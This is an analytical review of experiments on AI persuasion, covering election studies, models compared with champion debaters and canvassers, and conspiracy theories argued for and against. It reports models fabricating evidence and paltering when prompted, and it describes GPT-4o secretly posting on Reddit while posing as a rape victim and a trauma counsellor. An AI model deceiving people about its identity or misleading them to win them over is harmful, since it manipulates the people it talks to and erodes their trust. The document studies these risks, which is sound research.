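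The team randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, so the information prompt could have worked partly by changing the tone or length of the replies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a companion study in *Nature*, tested the effect of telling models to avoid facts and evidence. Before Canada's 2025 election, conversations with models arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, normally raised the share of participants who intended to vote for him by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 points under this restriction. The restriction made no significant difference to vote choice when models argued for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, or in a similar experiment in Poland. The evidence that facts cause the persuasion is therefore fairly good but not consistent.

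Facts also seem to change opinions more than behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked models to get people to sign real petitions. Of eight strategies, the information prompt was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies.

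### The cost in accuracy

In the third experiment, the information prompt made the four commercial models more persuasive but lowered the share of their claims that were accurate.

| Model | Prompt | Claims per conversation | Share rated accurate | Persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Information | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Any other | 2.9 | 90% | 8.5 |
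| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Information | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Any other | 9.4 | 78% | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | Information | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Any other | 8.3 | 82% | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | Information | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 |
| Grok-3 | Any other | 13.0 | 73% | 9.0 |

By these figures, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made roughly 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate claims per conversation with the information prompt, compared with 7 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones without it. Listeners heard more than twice as many accurate claims with the prompt, but about five times as many inaccurate ones. This may be because a model uses its best-supported facts first and has to use weaker ones when prompted for more.

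The reward model also slightly reduced the share of accurate claims from the Llama models, by 2.2 points. Training these models to imitate persuasive conversations raised the share by 4.9 points but did not make them detectably more persuasive.

To see what someone could achieve by combining all these methods, the team used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had started out disagreeing. They contained an average of 22.5 claims each, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

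A model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate, although Hackenburg and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as systematic. Among the downloadable models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The share of accurate claims rose from 40% for the smallest model to 74% for the largest. In the third experiment, the reward model made the commercial models slightly more persuasive with no detectable loss of accuracy.

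### Newer models against older ones

Some of the newer commercial models were less accurate than their predecessors. Averaged over all prompts, 76% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 89% for the August 2024 version. In the second experiment, 70% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older, and 71% for the small Llama model.

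GPT-4.5's accuracy is less certain than this result suggests, because it scored 81% on the same issues in the third experiment. But in both experiments it was eight to ten percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Newer models also made more claims, which may account for part of the decline. With the information prompt, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made 10.9 claims per conversation, and 84% were accurate. With the other prompts, GPT-4.5 made 8.3 claims, of which 82% were accurate, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made 9.4, of which 78% were accurate. When the models make similar numbers of claims, most of the accuracy gap between GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o disappears, but about half of the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o remains. This comparison is rough because the prompts differ. All these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the results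 can't show whether the decline continued in 2026 models.

### Whether inaccuracy itself persuades

Hackenburg and colleagues ran two tests, and both suggest that inaccurate claims are more likely a by-product of making more claims than the reason these models are persuasive.

In the first, they told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.5 percentage points. The persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error.

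This is a weak test because the model barely followed the instruction. With the information prompt, models made about nine claims per conversation, so a change of 2.5 percentage points adds only about one inaccurate claim every four or five conversations. An experiment that changed accuracy so little cannot establish that "AIs are equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying", as the subheading of Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* claims. In 2024, by contrast, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found that their models wrote their most persuasive arguments when the prompt allowed them to make things up.

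The second test compared all the combinations of model, prompt and training. For each experiment, the team fitted an equation of this form:

average change in opinion = a + b × total claims + c × inaccurate claims

Here b is the change associated with one more accurate claim, and b + c is the change associated with one more inaccurate claim. If inaccuracy were persuasive in itself, c would be positive. In the third experiment, b was 0.31 and c was −0.30, so an additional accurate claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points and an additional inaccurate claim with almost no gain. The estimate of c was also negative in the other experiments, though not always statistically significant.

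This result is consistent with truth having an advantage, with listeners responding to accurate claims and ignoring inaccurate ones, but it can't establish that because the inaccurate claims weren't assigned at random. Grok-3 made the most inaccurate claims in the third experiment and was also a fairly weak persuader, perhaps for unrelated reasons. In the first experiment, the least accurate models were also the smallest, and they probably argued badly in other ways. The safer conclusion is that inaccurate claims show no sign of being more persuasive than accurate ones. Filling a conversation with claims makes a model more persuasive, but more of those claims are then wrong.

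### Arguing for both candidates in an election

Lin and colleagues tested persuasion during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew the model would try to persuade them. In the US, a conversation of about six minutes with a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*.

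The next table shows how many more participants, in percentage points, said they would vote for a candidate after a model argued for that candidate than after a model argued for the opponent.

| Election | Candidate further to the left | Candidate further to the right |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris, 3.1 | Trump, 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney, 8.4 | Poilievre, 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski, 9.5 | Nawrocki, 6.3 |

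In all three countries, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right, according to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025). In *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), a commentary published alongside the study, Vargiu and Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". If a model's training text contains more errors in the arguments for one side, the model will presumably repeat them when it argues for that side, even if it is prompted to be truthful. This remains a hypothesis because the experiments did not vary what the models had learned.

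The difference in accuracy had no consistent effect on persuasion. The less accurate side won over slightly more voters in Canada and fewer in the US and Poland, and all three differences are within the margin of error.

The difference also doesn't show that the right-leaning candidates were the worse choice, or that the more accurate arguments were sound. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told AIhub in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and a fact-checker who scores one claim at a time will miss it.

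Like the other political experiments, these can't measure a truth advantage, but the election results give a hint about evidential value. The models moved votes towards either of the two Canadian candidates by similar amounts. If one candidate really was the better choice, a voter convinced by a model had learned almost nothing about which one it was.

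## Models against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Language models now beat champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing minds in typed conversation, apparently because they can make far more claims in the time available. Earlier studies compared models with advertisements or short essays. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models and people in the same kind of conversation, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The results also suggest that listeners are very poor at noticing inaccurate claims.

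### Who the human persuaders were

| Persuaders | Number | Experience and preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Members of an online survey panel |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament |
| Elite debaters | 56 | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Debaters who had also trained with a coaching tool |
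| Professional canvassers | 19 | Fundraisers from a UK firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations in their careers |

The experts had good reason to try hard, since they could win bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers also earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. The debaters had about an hour and a half of practice conversations, which got them used to the chat window but gave them no feedback on how persuasive they had been. They first got that feedback from the coaching tool, which let them review their past results, practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments.

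The first three experiments covered ten positions on UK policy and used the information prompt that had worked best in the earlier study of 19 models. The team measured persuasion as in that study, with a control group that chatted with a model about something non-political. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Across the experiments, the team tested six models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

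Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or a model. Many could probably have guessed, since the models' messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. They acknowledge that features like these may have slowed the human persuaders down.

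### The size of the lead

Across the first two experiments, the models moved listeners 13.9 points towards the assigned side. They beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points by one estimate, and by 6.0 when the team compared the debaters only with models in the same experiment. After coaching, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. The canvassers moved listeners 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the models they competed with. The models also beat both groups of laypeople, and no individual human persuader beat the models' average.

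Among listeners who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it. For human persuaders, the figure was between 24% and 34%, depending on the group.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied less on facts than on methods that might give people an advantage, such as telling stories or listening closely. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 points.

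The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Listeners talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. The listeners could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

This is the basis for the claim that the model was more than three times as effective. The gap of 14.7 pence is well established, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The model was prompted to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. In the earlier petition experiments, a general prompt to give information had been poor at getting people to act, so facts may work better when they are about the act itself.

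### Holding the models to human speed

To find out why the models were winning, the team made some of them write as briefly and slowly as a debater. It set targets of 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply. The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed the word limit only loosely, so the team reset it every day with this formula:

next target = (51 − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the planned conversations already collected and M is the average message length so far. If half the conversations were done and the average was 61 words, the next target would be 41, which would bring the final average back to 51. The actual final average was 55.

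| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before a reply | Points behind unconstrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Constrained models | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unconstrained models | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

When the models were limited to writing about as much as the coached champion debaters, they argued only about as well, so their lead came from being able to write more.

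The constraint also cut the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which funded the work, had already reported that claim density predicted persuasion in the study of 19 models. Listeners' ratings are consistent with that finding. Ratings of argument strength and of how much listeners had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100 under the constraint. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by only six or seven, and the constrained models seemed more human.

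If each claim added about 0.3 points, as the earlier study estimated, losing 25 claims should have lowered the effect by about 7.5 points. The actual drop was 4.2. That fits with diminishing returns, which the team allowed for by using the logarithm of the number of claims. On that scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the team found no reliable difference between models and people.

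The experiment gives stronger evidence that volume matters than that the number of claims does. The constraint reduced speed, length and the number of claims together, and a persuader with 55 words also has less room to answer objections or explain a point. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, but the team didn't vary the two separately. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument a particular listener cares about, or listeners might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

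### Accurate and inaccurate claims

The team then asked whether the claims had to be accurate to persuade. Across 13 conditions, each a type of human persuader or a version of a model, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues take this to suggest that the number of claims drives persuasion "whether or not they are accurate".

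That is a lot to conclude from 13 data points. The two counts overlap heavily, since a persuader who makes more claims usually makes a larger number of accurate ones. One or two unusual models could therefore account for much of the gap between 0.89 and 0.75.

Errors in the fact-checking would also produce a gap. An automated system only has to find claims to count them all, but to count the accurate ones it must also judge each claim correctly. Even if only accurate claims persuaded people, mistakes in judging them would make their count look like a weaker predictor than it is.

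The team's other analyses give the idea more support. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones were, and the same was true for listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. This conflicts with the study of 19 models, where in one experiment an additional inaccurate claim was associated with almost no gain in persuasion. Neither study randomly assigned true and false claims, so differences in models and topics could explain the disagreement. But the new result makes it harder to believe that listeners filter out false claims.

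Listeners also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost useless as a guide to accuracy. Their correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was just 0.05, so differences in accuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in the ratings.

The correlation may be low partly because someone who spots a wrong figure can take it for an honest mistake rather than a lie, and partly because any errors by the automated fact-checker would weaken a real correlation. Still, if listeners could reliably spot false claims, the correlation would probably have been well above 0.05.

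These results don't measure whether true positions are more persuasive than false ones, because the assigned positions were again policies rather than factual claims. To test the effect of accuracy directly, researchers would have to give listeners equal numbers of claims and randomly choose which listeners hear false ones. If inaccurate claims do persuade as well as accurate ones, a weak case loses much of its usual disadvantage.

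Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so replacing a human campaigner with a model could leave voters better or worse informed, depending on the model. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the models.

### What remained months later

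In September 2026, 2,782 listeners from the first three experiments rated their views again. Between five and ten months had passed, about ten for most of them. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, the team gave listeners a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months and detected no effect of either the model or the canvassers on how much the listeners donated.

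The remaining 1.9 points are a small effect, but they are evidence that some of the change was real. Listeners who had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to keep doing so ten months later. Hackenburg and colleagues had also thought the models' effects might fade faster, because long and rapid messages give people less opportunity to think of counterarguments, but they saw no sign of faster fading. About a seventh of the models' effect remained, compared with about a twentieth of the humans', although the human figure is too uncertain to show that the models' persuasion lasts longer.

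### Why elections show so little sign of it

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for AI's influence in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found none, though it ought to be visible in politics by now if models can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet they lost badly, and the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign governments' efforts seem no more effective. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

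Most of this evidence isn't about conversation. No advertisement can answer a voter's objection, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without their ads. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, before most of the models in these experiments existed. The midterms are good evidence against the idea that AI is already swinging elections, but weak evidence about what happens when a voter talks to a model.

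Text-message canvassing is a closer test, and its main problem is getting people to talk. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* followed Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia whose campaign sent 23,000 texts from a chatbot. About 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with it. If each of them had moved by the full 13.9 points that models achieved in the laboratory, the average shift among everyone the campaign texted would have been about a quarter of a point.

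A partner at Vector Political, a firm that runs such chatbots, told CBS News that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. Tadepalli attributes this figure to the same campaign as the 1.7%, but the firm was making a claim about its conversations in general. Vector trains its chatbots in deep canvassing, which was the least persuasive of the eight strategies in the study of 19 models, so campaigns may not yet be using these systems as effectively as they could.

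Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy, because participants have volunteered their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, likewise calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the bottleneck. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, a model costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is modest for a technology that can hold thousands of conversations at almost no cost.

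Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. They write that for mass persuasion, a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness, and that long conversations like theirs are hard to reproduce when listeners aren't paid. They add that their persuaders were strangers to the listeners, so the models' lead may not extend to friends or doctors whom people already trust. It also may not extend to speech, which canvassers normally use.

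Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives general impressions of real-world influence more weight than the experiments. On a broad definition of persuasion that includes building relationships and capturing attention, he puts current models between the typical person and the typical professional. He also thinks the donation result is overstated, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is such a small decision. AppcoUK's real campaigns for the charity raised about £36 per donor from people's own money.

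But Linch also describes a model that did well outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Its accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. GPT-4o had ranked at about the 78th in an earlier OpenAI test, where contractors only rated the quality of its written arguments. The forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so the model did not have to win their attention first. It also lied about who it was, posing in different posts as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

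## The same conspiracy theories argued for and against

Language models allowed to invent evidence can talk people into conspiracy theories about as well as out of them. Costello and colleagues found this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom discussed a theory they were unsure about with a model that either supported or rebutted it. Telling the model to use only accurate claims made it more persuasive when rebutting the theories than when supporting them, though it still convinced some people that the theories were true. One newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when prompted to support them.

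In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had earlier tested only rebuttals and found that these lowered belief by about 20%. The result held after the team corrected its data in September 2026.

### How the experiments worked

Each participant named a conspiracy theory and explained why they partly believed it and partly doubted it. A model condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The team kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, so each rating could rise or fall by at least 25 points. The team could then randomly assign each participant to arguments for or against the theory. If it had compared committed believers with committed sceptics, any difference in the results might have come from the people instead of the arguments.

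Each conversation began with the participant's explanation, so the model could respond to that person's reasons from the start. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and the typical conversation lasted between five and ten minutes. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, the model was prompted to argue as a confident expert and allowed to invent evidence, whichever side it was on.

The table shows the average change in belief, in points. If all the theories are false, the last column is the truth advantage.

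| Study | Model | Rise when the model supported the theory | Fall when the model rebutted it | Fall minus rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 |
| 3 | GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | +6.4 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | +9.2 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

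### Permission to invent evidence

For Study 1, the safety research organisation FAR.AI had retrained GPT-4o so that it almost never refused a request. Study 2 used the ordinary version, which supported the theories just as readily. Any safeguards OpenAI had built into GPT-4o made no detectable difference here. The gap between supporting and rebutting the theories was not statistically significant in either study.

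Hearing a case for one conspiracy theory also raised people's belief in other common ones that had not come up in the conversation, and hearing a case against one lowered it.

The effects varied by theory. In Study 1, the model raised belief that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job by 19 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 26 when it argued against it. For theories about COVID-19, it raised belief by about 20 points and lowered it by about 17. Only 43 people discussed the 2001 attacks, though, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

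None of the four studies had a control group that heard no persuasion, which makes small gaps between the two sides hard to interpret. Suppose that simply thinking about a theory for a few minutes lowers belief in it by d points. The measured fall is then d points too large and the measured rise d points too small, so

measured advantage = true advantage + 2d

A drift of one point would shift the result by two points, which is more than the gap in either Study 1 or Study 2. So these studies rule out a large truth advantage for GPT-4o, but not a small advantage for either truth or falsehood.

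### The accuracy instruction

In Study 3, the standard GPT-4o was instructed to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion. Its rebuttals lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but its arguments for the theories raised belief by only 4.6 points.

The model failed to support the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, which accounts for part of the drop. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these conversations and found that the model had often started presenting accurate information and then argued against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, slightly more than in a normal rebuttal.

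The rest of the drop came from weaker arguments. If x is the average rise when the model did support the theory, then

4.6 = 0.852 × x + 0.148 × (−14.4)

and x is about 7.9. This is close to the team's own estimate that truthful support kept 64% of the effect it had in Study 2, which would be 7.6 points. So of the 7.3 points lost between Study 2 and Study 3, roughly four came from weaker arguments and three from conversations that backfired. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model changing sides, but by this arithmetic the weaker arguments mattered at least as much.

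The distinction matters because someone could train a model to stop changing sides, but it would still have the disadvantage of having to argue for a conspiracy theory with accurate claims. The theories that GPT-4o would support truthfully were probably the more defensible ones. To estimate this disadvantage, the team therefore identified the rebuttal conversations about theories the model would also have been willing to support, and compared only those with the conversations in which it did support the theory. Support was 3.1 points less effective than rebuttal, but the margin of error runs from 0.1 to 6.1 points.

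The prompt in Study 3 also removed the permission to invent evidence, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction to be accurate was responsible for the result or whether removing the permission would have been enough. The instruction offers little protection against deliberate misuse, since a propagandist can leave it out. It is more useful to companies, which write the prompts for their own products and could include it in all of them.

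### True claims for a false conclusion

Even with this instruction, the model raised belief in conspiracy theories. It seems to have done this mainly by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which is passively failing to mention something relevant. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that tells a customer about an investment fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. The paper also reports that training two small Llama models on human approval made them palter more often and more harmfully.

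A model can draw on many true facts to argue misleadingly for conspiracy theories. For example, a model arguing that aircraft spray chemicals to control the population could mention that the US Navy secretly released bacteria over San Francisco in 1950, and that scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Both statements are true, but neither shows that the trails behind ordinary aircraft contain anything sinister. A listener who hears both without being told what the trails are made of may well find the theory plausible.

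Even when they were allowed to lie, the models could argue for conspiracy theories using mostly claims that passed a fact-check. An automated fact-checker scored every checkable claim from 0 to 100, and Costello and colleagues counted those below 40 as false. When the version of GPT-4o without safeguards supported the theories, 26.5% of the claims it made for its side were false, compared with 11.8% when it rebutted them.

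The team then looked at the quarter of supporting conversations with the highest average accuracy. Belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3, close to each study's average for all supporting conversations. A fact-checker who scored one of these transcripts claim by claim would rate it well, even though it had moved someone towards a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion, and suggest that the two may be only weakly related.

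This comparison has a weakness, because accuracy wasn't randomly assigned and some theories have more evidence behind them than others. Some participants chose the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is a much more open question than whether the moon landings were faked. The most accurate conversations may include more of these partly plausible theories, and a participant who moves a few points towards one isn't clearly making a mistake. Study 3 is better evidence, because the accuracy instruction applied to every theory and the model still raised belief.

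### Newer models and GPT-5.2

Study 4 tested four newer models with their normal safeguards. Averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 20.1 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 20.3 points.

The individual models differed more. Claude was better at supporting the theories than rebutting them, and Gemini was better at rebutting them. Judging by the margins of error, neither gap is likely to be due to chance alone. But Gemini supported the theory in only 88% of the conversations where it was supposed to. If the other 12% lowered belief as much as GPT-4o's failures to support the theory did, Gemini raised belief by about 20 points when it did support the theory, and about half of its apparent advantage at rebutting disappears.

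These effects are considerably larger than GPT-4o's. The newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, roughly twice as many as the standard GPT-4o, so writing more may again have made the models more persuasive. The participants were also different, so we can't credit the whole gain to the models.

The models that made more false claims were not more persuasive. Among claims supporting the theories, 40.7% of Claude's were false, compared with 82.1% of Grok's and 88.6% of Gemini's. Claude raised belief in the theories the most and Gemini the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with the political experiments, where inaccurate claims did not appear to be more persuasive than accurate ones.

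GPT-5.2 received the same instructions, but when prompted to raise belief in a conspiracy theory, it lowered belief by 14.0 points. It supported the theory in only 21.4% of these conversations, argued against it in 62.5%, and declined in 15.6%, so the result reflects its compliance more than its ability to persuade. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, even though the prompt allowed it to make things up.

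A model that declines to argue for a conspiracy theory leaves the listener's belief where it was, whereas arguing against the theory can change that belief. When asked to spread a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it most of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol later did much the same in the False Claim test.

Other companies' safeguards seem to cover different topics. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agree to persuade people to do extreme things, such as join a violent movement, while Gemini 3 Pro agrees to nearly anything. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 supported conspiracy theories in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. Anthropic may have trained its models to refuse the most dangerous requests but not requests to argue for ordinary falsehoods. Costello and colleagues conclude that developers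 have to build in resistance to such requests deliberately, since three of the four companies' models lacked it.

### Signs that truth has an edge

Large changes in belief were more common when the model rebutted a theory, which the averages don't show. In Study 1, rebuttals moved 16% of listeners by at least 40 points, while support for the theories moved only 8% that far. Smaller shifts, of 10 or 20 points, were more common when the model supported the theory. Study 4 found the same pattern. The model's support seems to have persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while its rebuttals more often got people to abandon a theory altogether.

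How strongly persuasion counts as evidence of truth therefore depends on how large a shift counts as being convinced. For shifts of at least 40 points, the ratio in Study 1 is 16 to 8, or 2, so with even prior odds, a listener who has moved that far has a 67% chance of having moved towards the truth. For smaller shifts, the ratio is about 1 or slightly below.

Some of this difference may come from the scale. Listeners in the rebuttal group of Study 1 started at 55 on average. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, so if both groups started near 55, more people had room for a very large fall than for a very large rise.

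Corrections also favoured the truth. After hearing a case for a theory, every listener read that the model might have used false information. They then talked to a second model, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points in Study 1 and 14.6 in Study 2, leaving listeners more sceptical than at the start. In Study 4, people who had heard a case against a theory also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of that case persisted.

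People didn't cling to their new beliefs once they learned where those beliefs had come from, but the correction had nearly every advantage. It came within minutes, began with an admission of the deception, and addressed the exact claims the listener had just heard. Someone who picks up a conspiracy theory from a chatbot at home is unlikely to get any of this. The experiments also don't show whether a second model arguing for the theory could undo a rebuttal just as thoroughly.

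The largest asymmetry was in what people would say in public. Before and after the conversation in Study 4, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it. Nobody published the posts, because the team did not want to spread conspiracy theories. After a rebuttal, the share of people who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2.

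Arguing for the theory had much less effect than arguing against it. It raised the share of people who would post in favour by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, neither quite statistically significant, and by about 4 points with Gemini. With GPT-5.2 the share fell by 20.8 points, because that model mostly argued against the theory even when assigned to support it. Among conversations where the model argued its assigned side, rebuttals changed the share about three times as much as support did.

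Changes in belief can't explain this gap, because the two sides had moved beliefs by similar amounts. The gap was just as large among people whose belief had not moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues think that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, since spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If that is right, people should pass on chatbots' falsehoods less readily than their corrections. But what people say they would share is only a rough guide to what they do share, and a theory can affect how someone votes or whether they get vaccinated even if they never post about it.

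### How listeners rated the two sides

Participants in Study 1 preferred the model that misled them. They rated its arguments at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the model that rebutted the theory. They also said it was more collaborative and told them more that they hadn't heard before. They rated the two models as about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more when the model had supported the theory. The results of Study 2 were similar. One likely reason for the preference is that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a rebuttal meant being told they were wrong to take the idea seriously.

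This finding also appears in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper and in the discussion of the July 2026 version. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies and kept only the conversations in which the model argued its assigned side, they reported the opposite. Ratings were 0.23 standard deviations higher for the models that rebutted the theories, and trust was 0.09 higher. Costello and colleagues do not explain the contradiction.

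Studies 3 and 4 could have reversed the pattern, but the reversal would have to be large. Studies 1 and 2 supply about half of the pooled conversations, and in them the models that supported the theories led by roughly 0.3 standard deviations on most ratings. The other half would need to favour the rebutting models by about 0.7 to produce the pooled result. The trust figures also look suspicious, because Studies 1 and 2 found differences of 0.10 and 0.09 in favour of the supporting models, while the pooled analysis found 0.09 in favour of the rebutting ones. A reversed sign in the pooled analysis would explain both results, though this is only a guess. Until the team clarifies this, the separate results from Studies 1 and 2 are safer to rely on, and they suggest that listeners can rate a model highly even when it misleads them.

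People who trusted AI more at the start changed their beliefs more, whether the AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. More educated people were slightly harder to persuade, and political views, religion and age made no reliable difference.

### How well conspiracy theories represent false claims

Costello and colleagues use conspiracy theories as a proxy for claims that are poorly supported but that people still care about. They acknowledge that some conspiracy theories are true. If a share t of the theories that people chose were true, then "rebuttal" was the false side in those cases. Assuming that truth has the same advantage A whichever side it is on, the experiment would measure

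(1 − t) × A − t × A = (1 − 2t) × A

If one theory in five were true, a real advantage of 10 points would be measured as 6 points. The measured advantage would fall to nearly zero only if about half of the theories were true, which is hard to believe of a list that includes theories about the moon landings and the attacks of 2001. Mislabelled theories could therefore hide part of a truth advantage in Studies 1 and 2, but they probably couldn't hide a large advantage.

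The selection of participants matters more, because the team kept only people who were unsure and so left out every theory that a given person found absurd. The results therefore apply to falsehoods that participants already found somewhat plausible. Durmus and her colleagues at Anthropic had found that readers barely changed their minds when a model argued against facts they already knew, so truth presumably does much better against the full range of false claims, including those nobody would believe.

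Conspiracy theories may also be unusually easy to defend. Someone defending a theory about a secret plot can explain any missing evidence by saying the plotters hid it, an explanation that isn't available for a false claim about the boiling point of a liquid. On the other hand, the models' training text includes decades of investigations and debunking articles, which make the famous theories easier to rebut.

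Rebuttals also seem to work on falsehoods other than conspiracy theories. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a model argue with 955 people against either a conspiracy theory or some other unwarranted belief. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary of the experiment, participants' confidence in both kinds of belief fell.

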